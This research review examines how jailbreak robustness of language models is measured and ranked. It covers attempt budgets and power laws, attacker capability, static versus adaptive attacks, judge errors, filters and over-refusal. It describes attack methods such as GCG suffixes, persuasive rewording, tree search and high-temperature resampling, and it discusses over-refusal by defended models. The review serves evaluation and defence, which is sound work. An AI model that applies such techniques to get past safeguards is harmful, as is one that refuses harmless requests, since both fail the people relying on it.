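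In the transfer test, the researchers tuned GCG strings on one model and used them on Qwen3-8B. The paper's setup section names Tulu 3 8B, after preference optimisation, as the source model, but the table and the discussion of the results name Qwen2.5-0.5B. Success rose over the first few steps of tuning on the source model, then levelled off at 15%, or 6% on a second set of requests, JailbreakBench. The attack had about five times the average efficiency of GCG used directly on Qwen3-4B, but it succeeded less than half as often. The researchers didn't run GCG directly on Qwen3-8B, so the 15% may reflect the target's robustness as well as poor transfer.

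Ten steps is also very few for GCG, which researchers often run for hundreds, so a longer search might change its results considerably. None of the models had more than about 8 billion parameters. The study is better evidence that the choice of unit and attack matters than of how current commercial models would rank.

### From one attempt to a thousand

Hughes and colleagues continued to 10,000 attempts per request. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.6% of the time, but random changes succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the rate was 50% within 100 attempts and 89% within 10,000. They found that the per-goal success rate after N attempts roughly followed a power law,

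−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a sets how hard the model is to break at the first attempt, and b sets how quickly more attempts help. Many models had similar values of b but quite different values of a. If two models have the same b, the one with the larger a is harder to break at any number of attempts. With b = 0.3, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate against a model with twice the a, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10.

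If b differs, the order can change. Suppose model A has a = 3 and b = 0.2, while model B has a = 6 and b = 0.35.

| Attempts per goal | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% |
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 59% |

B looks 20 times as robust as A at one attempt, but at 1,000 attempts it is the weaker model.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains where the power law comes from. The failure rate for any single goal shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts, but some goals have such a tiny chance of success that attacks still fail after thousands of attempts. If there are enough of these goals, the average over all goals follows a power law, and b depends on how the goals' chances of success are distributed near zero. The success rate after one attempt therefore depends mostly on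 a model's easy goals, while the rate after 1,000 depends mostly on how many very hard goals it has. In Hughes and colleagues' data, success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks on that model had succeeded for every goal, so there were no very hard goals left to slow the rise.

Later work has revised the law. The N^(−α) law that Feng and colleagues derived for unbroken goals agrees with Hughes and colleagues' formula when success rates are high. If a tester has measured ASR@n, the rate after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

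1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts leaves about 40% of the previously unbroken goals unbroken. Using data from 100 attempts per goal, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a method that applied each goal's observed success rate directly.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a clean power law. In tests on five small open models, the exponent changed slowly as attempts increased. If it keeps rising, as Biroli's model predicts, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate success at large budgets. This fits the results of Hughes and colleagues, whose forecasts from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 were too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break. Other researchers had reported that success eventually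 speeds up and follows an exponential curve, but Biroli thinks small test sets could explain this. Under any of these accounts, forecasting success at ten times as many attempts seems fairly safe, but at 1,000 times as many, the accounts could give different rankings of the models.

Nor do more attempts remove source bias. Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two models, with 1,000 attempts per goal.

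| Attack | Success on GPT-4.1-mini | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75% | 100% |
| Random changes to the text | 93% | 98% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 100% | 99% |

The version of ADV-LLM used in the comparison had been tuned to attack Llama 3 8B, a close relative of one of the two target models. It was the only attack that showed a large difference between the targets.

### Hours of expert work

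The strongest attacks still often come from people, whose effort is hard to express in FLOPs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this effort by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, they took 10 minutes on one leading system and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

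The two times measure different kinds of work. For the first system, the experts found and applied a publicly known weakness, so someone else had already done most of the development work. For the second, they had to invent a new attack. An expert at the time would have faced that 40-fold difference, but the second system might not have taken 40 times as long to break if nobody had published anything about either.

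Attackers also improve. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, calls time to jailbreak "a pretty rough metric" and says the team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences have improved. The team could therefore probably do more in an hour by the time it tested a later model. If so, jailbreak times understate how much defences have improved, and they put newer models at a disadvantage in any ranking that mixes old and new tests.

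The hours a jailbreak takes also depend on what the attacker is trying to get. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A model could therefore rank first or last depending on whether its developer had concentrated on the category being tested.

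### The attacker's skill

Equal hours or attempts are not equal effort if the attackers differ in ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using language models as attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. Before testing, they removed the attacker models' own safety training so that a refusal to write attacks wouldn't look like a lack of skill.

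They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For a score or success rate p, let logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit score minus the target's. For each target, they took the most successful attack by each attacker and fitted a straight line to the results. The typical line was

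logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

An attacker with the same exam score as the target would succeed on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scored 62% and the target 82%, the predicted success rate would fall to about 7%. The table applies the formula to two imaginary targets.

| Attacker's exam score | Success on a target scoring 60% | Success on a target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 2% |
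| 80% | 71% | 31% |

The gap in robustness between targets depends on which attacker the tester chose, even though every target faces the same attacker and the same number of attempts. The second target looks five times as robust as the first with the weak attacker, but only a little over twice as robust with the strong one.

The formula doesn't fit every model. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of unusually strict safety training. An exam score is also only a rough measure of attacking skill, since a developer could train a low-scoring model specifically to write jailbreaks.

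In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the target's exam score explained 83% of the variation in robustness, once they had left out the four Llama models. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no such pattern in data from a public competition, where capability on a different exam explained under 10% of the variation. The institute attributes most of the differences between systems to how much developers invested in defences. One likely reason for the disagreement is that the competition's attacks came from people. All the closed reasoning models in Panfilov and colleagues' study scored higher than every attacker model, whereas skilled people may have outwitted even the most capable systems in the competition. If so, a ranking based on weak attacker models partly measures how capable the targets are.

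### Equal effort or effort until success?

After choosing a unit of effort and an attacker, testers still have to decide when to stop. They can apply the same amount of effort to every model and compare success rates, or attack each model until they reach a chosen success rate and compare the effort required.

A fixed budget is easier to plan and gives every model the same opportunity to fail, but it is of little use for comparing models if it is too large or too small for them. Ten steps of the template attack broke all three sizes of Qwen2.5 on at least 94% of requests, which hid a nearly threefold difference in the effort needed to break them. With a very small budget, the attack success rate may be close to zero for every model.

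Measuring effort until success avoids this, and it is closer to how engineers judge locks and ciphers. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the computer security term "work factor" for the effort needed to break a system. The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on chance, especially when it comes from a single search by a person or small team. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. The times taken by two searches of the same model would then differ by a factor of ten or more 18% of the time, and by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. On that assumption, if one model takes 30 minutes to break and another takes five hours, that is weak evidence that the second is harder to break, while 10 minutes against seven hours is fairly strong evidence. Real searches may be less erratic, but only repeated searches can show by how much.

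Some searches never succeed, so testers need an upper limit on effort. Effort recorded as infinite means only that the attack didn't reach the success threshold within that limit, which was ten steps for GCG on Qwen3-4B. The threshold can also change which model ranks as more robust, because the models' curves of attack success against effort may cross above or below it.

For automated attacks, testers don't have to choose between fixing the budget and measuring effort until success. If they give every model the same maximum budget and record when each goal was first achieved, one curve shows both the success rate at any budget and the effort needed to reach any success rate. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend publishing failure rates across a range of budgets. With human experts, repeated searches are expensive, and someone who has already broken a model can't search it again without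 knowing what worked. Effort until success is probably the fairer rule for them, provided that several people search each model independently and the testers set the time limit before anyone begins. Otherwise they may give up sooner on the models they expect to be strong.

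## Does the order of models survive when attacks are adapted?

An attacker who can adapt can still send the attacks in a fixed pool unchanged. So if the threat model allows those attacks and the judge stays the same, a model's attack success rate on the pool is a lower bound on its rate under the best attack.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) formalizes this argument. It compares an attacker who must use the same attack on every input with one who can choose the best attack for each. Suppose one attack works on half of a set of requests and a second works on the other half. Each attack succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who matches the attack to the request succeeds every time.

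A lower bound doesn't indicate how far above it the true value lies, so ranking models by their lower bounds can put them in the wrong order.

| | Success of the pool | Success of the best adapted attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 90% | 85 points |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

On the pool, A looks four times as robust as B, but adapted attacks succeed on A more than twice as often as on B. Write P for a model's rate on the pool and G for its gap. A stays more robust than B only if P_A + G_A is less than P_B + G_B, which is the same as

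G_A − G_B < P_B − P_A

In the table, the gaps differ by 65 points, while A's lead on the pool is only 15. The order can survive large gaps if they are similar. If adapting the attacks had added 60 points to both models, A would still lead, 65% to 80%.

A static test doesn't measure either gap, and there are good reasons to expect them to differ. The pool may suit one model better than another, or a developer may have trained a model on the attacks in it. A model that already does badly also has less room to get worse. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, let an attacker choose, for each model, the injection template that the model was least likely to recognise. On new runs, this cut GPT-5.4's recognition of the injection by 19.6 percentage points. No other model's rate changed, because GPT-5.4's was the only one with room to fall. (They measured whether models noticed the attack,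 which is not the same as whether it worked.)

### Forty-nine image classifiers, tested again

The best historical evidence comes from image classifiers. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two follow the classifier's gradient and adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one tries random changes using only the classifier's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack needs no manual tuning, so every classifier faces the same procedure, though the altered images differ from one classifier to another.

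Croce and Hein ran it on 49 classifiers from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had published. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was within 0.03 points of its published figure, which its developers had obtained with an unusually thorough attack of their own.

Most developers of such defences had already attacked their own models, but only with one standard gradient method or a weaker version of it. The results therefore show what happens to a ranking when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one, which is not strictly the same as replacing a static attack with an adaptive one.

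The largest group had 25 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The table shows the six with the highest published accuracy under attack.

| Published place | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | New place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 26.9% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 59.5% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 36.6% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 29.4% | 21 |
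| 6 | 58.0% | 53.4% | 4 |

Five of the eight classifiers with the highest published results lost between 23 and 40 points. Most of the other 20 lost less than six points and kept roughly the same order. As the condition above would predict, the order held where the gaps were similar but not where a few were much larger.

Three classifiers at the bottom of the ranking, with published accuracies of 32%, 31% and 16%, all fell below 0.3% under adapted attacks. The first had looked twice as robust as the third, but neither had any useful robustness.

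In one comparison of nine classifiers for handwritten digits, no future attack can change which model ranks first. The top model kept 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a mathematical proof shows that no permitted change to the images can push its accuracy below 93.3%. AutoAttack had already pushed the other eight below 92.9%. Such a proof needs a precise limit on what the attacker may change, which jailbreaks lack.

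### Why RobustBench accepts other attacks

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack as the standard test for a public leaderboard, which soon had more than 120 entries. They also invited other researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks. If AutoAttack were the only test, developers might build defences that stop its four attacks without making the classifier robust.

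AutoAttack alone can also overestimate robustness. One classifier had a published accuracy of 52.4% under attack, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that the random search had done much better than the gradient attacks, a known sign that a test may overestimate robustness. When they ran the random search from 30 starting points instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever the random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved.

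The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have no usable gradient, behave randomly or run their own search on each input, because testers usually need a tailored attack for these. These are the models whose results are likely to change most when attacks are adapted. Excluding them makes the order of the remaining models more trustworthy, but it also means the leaderboard covers fewer defences.

The leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack result and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. For the top three entries at the time of the paper, the two figures differed by at most 0.06 points and gave the same order. But researchers don't run extra attacks on every entry, so the second figure can depend on how much effort went into attacking each model.

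In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) called RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness and said its entries are tested with AutoAttack.

### Mixed results for language models

There is less evidence on language models. In some cases the order reverses, in some the models end up tied, and in others the order holds.

Phi 4 Mini looked more robust than Llama 3 8B against GCG attacks tuned on Llama, but less robust when the attacks were tuned on each model separately. The safety-trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was harder to break than the original model with one adaptive attack and easier with another, so the order can change even between two adaptive attacks. *GuardVal* (2025), which refines its prompts over several rounds, ranked models differently from existing static benchmarks. Its ranking also changed with the type of harm.

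GPT-3.5 Turbo looked far weaker than three other models when Andriushchenko and colleagues used their general template, but their final attacks succeeded on every request for all four.

When Nasr and colleagues tested four models without added defences, the order held, apart from a tie between the two weakest. However, only GPT-5 Mini was still clearly ahead of the rest under the adaptive search. Four models are also too few to support a firm conclusion, since two unrelated rankings of four would match exactly one time in 24.

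In a much larger test, the models also kept their order, but the gaps between them shrank. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One set of attacks disguised each request with fixed templates. In another, a language model reworded the request persuasively, without seeing the target's response. The third was an adaptive tree search, which tried several rewordings, developed the most promising and dropped the rest. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

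| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasive rewording, one attempt | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fable 5 was the most robust against every attack. It looked seven times as robust as Opus 4.8 against persuasion but only 1.7 times as robust against the tree search. Fable 5.1 was clearly the weakest against persuasion, but its difference from Opus 4.8 under the tree search is small enough to be due to chance.

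Much of Fable 5's remaining lead came from giving no answer. Among the prompts that each model answered, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. Giving no answer is still protection, so the lower overall attack success rate counts in Fable 5's favour. But the similar rates on answered prompts suggest that Fable 5 would lose most of its advantage over Opus 4.8 if an attacker found a way to make it answer more often.

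The comparison with Fable 5.1 is less certain because Franco tested it some months later with a different attacker model. The tree search was only three levels deep, so a deeper search might separate the models again or bring them closer.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn rankings

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 commercial models for the technology company Cisco. They tested each model with 2,006 single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message. Across the 15 models, they also ran a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker continues the conversation. The models ranked differently under the two kinds of attack. The table shows nine of the models, from most to least robust against single-turn attacks.

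| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, although its single-turn rate was more than 15 times that of Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro fell from fourth of these nine models in the single-turn ranking to eighth in the multi-turn ranking.

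The report gives little evidence that the multi-turn column shows the result of adapting the attacks. Conley and Chang say that the attacker "can adapt across turns", and they sort the attacks into strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. But they don't explain who or what writes each new message, or how it depends on the model's last reply. According to Cisco's own summary, all the models faced the same banks of prompts. If the later messages were written in advance, these were static attacks split over several turns.

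The single-turn and multi-turn tests must also have used different attacks, and perhaps different goals, because all three of Amazon's Nova models did better against the multi-turn attacks. An attacker allowed several turns can stop after one, so for any given goal the best multi-turn attack must do at least as well as the best single message. Nova 2 Lite's first place is therefore weak evidence that it would resist a capable attacker over several turns.

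Cisco sells a security product, AI Defense, and argues in its summary of the study that protection has to come from outside the model. So it has a reason to stress that every model can be broken, but no obvious reason to prefer one ranking of the models over another. The study is good evidence that rankings depend on the kind of attack, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

### What a rank correlation can hide

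A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate Spearman's version for n models without ties, find the number of places d that each model moves, square it and add up the results:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's version, τ, is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders.

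For the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the rank correlation (ρ) between the published order and the AutoAttack order is only 0.38. It rises to 0.94 without the five classifiers that started near the top and fell furthest. For the nine models in the Cisco table, ρ is 0.40. Those nine include all eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 points, so ρ for all 15 models is probably somewhat higher.

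Two rankings can correlate highly even if they disagree about which model is best, the difference that matters most to someone choosing a model. If two rankings of ten models differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 0.99 and τ is 0.96. Swapping the fifth and sixth instead would give the same values. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared two sets of harmful requests and found values of ρ above 0.98 for attackers' average efficiency, although two neighbouring models had swapped places under two of the three attacks. Those swaps were in the middle of the table, which the correlation alone wouldn't have shown.

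No study published in 2026 seems to have calculated a rank correlation between static and adaptive attacks on the same language models. The closest is *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which compares an existing static safety ranking of 24 models with their results on newly generated harmful prompts. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (Kendall's τ = −0.016).

The disagreement came mainly from the mix of tests in the static ranking and had little to do with attacks. That ranking averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its output contains harmful language, and the two groups favoured different models. With only the refusal tests, τ rose to 0.67, which means the rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of models. Separate runs of the prompt generator produced rankings that agreed with each other more closely (τ of about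 0.93), so chance differences between sets of prompts explain only a small part of the remaining disagreement.

Deniz and colleagues gave every model the same new prompts, so their results show the effect of replacing a static test with a fresh one, not with an adaptive one. The results are somewhat reassuring about source bias. The researchers had guided the generation of prompts by using three small open models to identify which ones were difficult. When they used three commercial models instead, the new ranking agreed with the old one about as well as two ordinary runs agreed with each other.

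Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, found that the quality of the attacks had a larger effect. They collected attacks from people playing a hacking game against seven models, and kept the 210 that worked best on average across all seven. Leaving out each model's results on attacks built against it didn't change the ranking, perhaps because the selection had favoured attacks that transferred. But when a language model adapted the attacks to new scenarios and then back to the original ones, which made them weaker, the new ranking's ρ with the original was only 0.57. About one in ten random rankings would have agreed with the original at least that well.

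For someone choosing a model, the gap between the chosen model and the best one may be more useful than a correlation. In the example of models A and B, choosing A because of its pool score leaves a gap of 50 points, the difference between 90% and 40%. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated a similar gap for 44 models. They chose the model that gave the fewest harmful answers on some categories of request, then tested it on the others. The chosen models gave harmful answers 11.3% of the time on average, while in every test at least one of the 44 gave none. When they divided the requests at random instead of by category, the gap was only about 3 points. Some of the gap reflects luck, because they identified the best model only after seeing the results. They also changed the requests rather than the attacks, but testers could make the same calculation with static and adaptive results.

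## What else must be the same before success rates can be compared?

Even if testers adapt their attacks to every model and spend the same effort on each, the success rates may not be comparable, because they also depend on the requests, the counting rule, the judge and each model's settings. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers often ignore such differences and draw conclusions their numbers don't support.

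Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on an old drug survive for three, nobody can conclude that the new drug is better, however many patients took part. An attack success rate likewise estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack achieves a certain kind of goal. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each rate measures its probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. A confidence interval accounts only for chance, so it can't show that either condition is met.

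To define the quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack. The source model is one of these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a procedure

(L₀, D₀, J₀) → T

Here L₀ is the source model, D₀ is the set of requests used to build the attacks, J₀ is the judge that scores them during building, and T is the resulting set of attacks. If L₀ is one of the models being compared, the success rate against it estimates a different quantity than the success rates against the others, which causes source bias. D₀ and J₀ can cause similar problems. An attack may work better on the requests it was tuned on than on new ones, or, if J₀ also scores the final results, it may have been tuned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

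Systems can also rank differently depending on whether they are compared by how often they give unsafe answers under attack or by how much attacks raise that rate. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tests each system with and without attacks, and treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Suppose one system gives unsafe answers 20% of the time normally and 25% under attack, while another goes from 1% to 15%. The first system's rate rises less, but the second system is still safer under attack.

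### The best of 392 responses against a single response

Chouldechova and colleagues' first case study is about Generation Exploitation, a method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that determine which words the model produces. Its developers reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG.

For each request, the developers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search but sampled only one response, using the final suffix. Their 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single response is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have used 392 of the suffixes GCG produced during its search.

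They then repeated the experiment with 49 responses to each request under each setting. When they counted one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). When they counted the best of the 49, the success rate rose with temperature.

At higher temperatures, more requests had some chance of success. If a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the rest, the success rate is still 20% after sampling 49 responses per request. If it instead complies with each request 20% of the time, nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 samples.

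With enough attempts, even plain requests can do as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at the very high temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for plain requests with one response each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. Nguyen and colleagues measured 50% by repeating plain requests at a temperature of 0.8, a common default, so the effect doesn't need an extreme setting.

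The rule for counting successes also matters when researchers try several variants of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, for each of two attacks, the best variant failed on some requests where other variants succeeded.

The requests may also be unsuitable. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A model can look less robust on such requests simply because it answers questions it is allowed to answer.

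### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Let a be the true probability that an attack succeeds. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes make up a fraction a of the attempts and failures make up the remaining 1 − a, so with one attempt per goal

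expected success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. When a = 0.5, the judge's accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so its error rates on each model can be calculated from its accuracy and the measured success rate.

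| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge counts (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge wrongly counts (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is stricter about counting attacks as successful against model A than against model B, so B looks weaker. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy for each model would not reveal the problem.

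If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, and its true positive rate is higher than its false positive rate, the expected measured success rates rank the models correctly, but the ratios between them may be wrong. Suppose attacks really succeed 1% of the time on one model and 5% on another, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. The expected measured rates are 3.9% and 7.4%, so a fivefold difference looks less than twofold. Small false positive rates therefore matter most for robust models, because nearly every attempt on them is a failure that the judge could count as a success.

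A tester who knows the error rates can solve the equation for a:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models in the table. But the tester needs people to label a sample of responses from each model, and researchers rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

Changing the judge has reversed which of two models had the higher success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues' jailbreak paper. With a rule-based judge, the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with a language model as judge, they were 64% and 36%.

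A different judge doesn't always change the order of the models. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges on three small open models, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable according to all three judges. The results for individual attacks depended far more on the judge. A check for refusal phrases counted 96% of requests translated into less common languages as successful, while a language model counted 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses the researchers examined, the model had just translated the request back into English.

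Estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels and found that HarmBench's classifier matched the labels on 88% of 400 responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the same classifier correctly judged only 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of Gemma 3 27B's, on a set where guessing would score 50%.

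The main reason is probably the choice of responses. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and they considered 22% of those harmful. That selection excludes obvious refusals, which almost any judge classifies correctly. The 45% and 58% are therefore poor estimates of accuracy in an ordinary test, but good evidence that the same judge can be less accurate on one model's responses than on another's.

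In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their judge on each model separately. Its false positive rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it missed about a quarter of real jailbreaks on both Gemini and Grok 4.3. They conclude that judge error doesn't affect their comparison of models. This is well supported for Gemini and Grok, but the samples of 100 responses for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no real jailbreaks, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

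### Settings that change the target

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a tester attacked. The system prompt, for instance, contains standing instructions that carry more weight with the model than a user's messages. The company behind a finished app writes that prompt, but a customer with direct access to the model can write a new one. Timm and colleagues count the system prompt among the parts of the input an attacker can manipulate. A customer with direct access could realistically use such an attack, but someone typing into the app could not.

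Many models also let the user choose how long they reason before answering. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model or a separate monitor has more chances to notice the attack. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at the highest reasoning level available, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still proved more robust, so the difference in settings probably doesn't explain their lead.

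Testers can't assume that turning reasoning on shifts every model's robustness in the same direction. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable to prompt injection in nearly every test, perhaps because it made the model better at carrying out the injected task. Kimi K2 showed the opposite pattern in the injection competition.

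Success rates also depend on the tools a model can use. Timm and colleagues tested every model as a plain chatbot, so their results don't show how the models would rank as agents. As the VentureBeat figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, even a single model can resist every injection in one environment but usually fail in another after enough attempts.

Identical settings do not always make models' success rates comparable. Two companies may use the label "high" for reasoning levels that involve different amounts of computation, and a temperature that is normal for one model may be unusual for another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Researchers measuring toxic speech in Canada, for example, need a common definition but different tests in English and French. Each model's default settings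 may be the better choice for comparing how robust models are in normal use.

### A bare model or a deployed system?

Companies often add filters that block harmful requests to a model or harmful answers from it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scored jailbreaks with and without such filters. The table shows its results for PAIR on two open models, with the filter LlamaGuard checking both the request and the answer.

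| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the bare model | 94% | 25% |
| Attempts that LlamaGuard did not catch | 9% | 24% |

To succeed against the whole system, an attack must get past the filter and work on the model, so the overall success rate can't be higher than the lower figure in a column. At most 9% of these attacks succeed against Mistral with LlamaGuard, which makes it look more robust than Llama 2 without a filter, even though Mistral without a filter is much weaker.

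But these attacks targeted the models, not the filter. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks usually got past the filters they tested. The low figures for LlamaGuard show how much a filter can change a ranking, but not how well the filter would resist someone trying to evade it.

The right target depends on the question. A company that plans to build its own product around a model needs to know how the bare model behaves, because the company may use a different filter or none. Someone who wants to know what criminals could get from a commercial chatbot should test the whole system, including its filters. Problems arise when a ranking mixes the two, for example by comparing an open model running on the tester's own computer with a closed one behind its developer's filters.

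*ChannelGuard* (2026) recommends recording what stopped each attack and including at least one test without the provider's filter, if possible. Its results don't support the claim that open models are generally less safe, so it groups the results by whether a filter was present. Testers often can't switch off a closed model's filter, in which case they can only measure the system as a whole.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that anyone who downloads an open model's parameters can run it without filters and can also alter the parameters to remove its tendency to refuse. It therefore tests open models both with and without their safeguards. A low jailbreak rate through a company's website is weak evidence about what someone could do with the downloaded model.

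### Models that refuse too much

A model that refuses every request would be useless, but its jailbreak success rate of 0% would put it top of any ranking based on that rate alone. Less extreme versions of this problem affect real defences. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of a defence called RT on Llama 2 7B. The average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak fell from 14.2% to 2.2%, but the share of requests the model answered on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, also fell, from 72% to 30%.

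The sample was only 50 XSTest questions, but a drop of 42 points is too large to be due to chance. The model still answered 96.6% of ordinary instructions, compared with 99.3% before, so a test using only those would have missed most of the increase in refusals. To detect excessive refusal, testers need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
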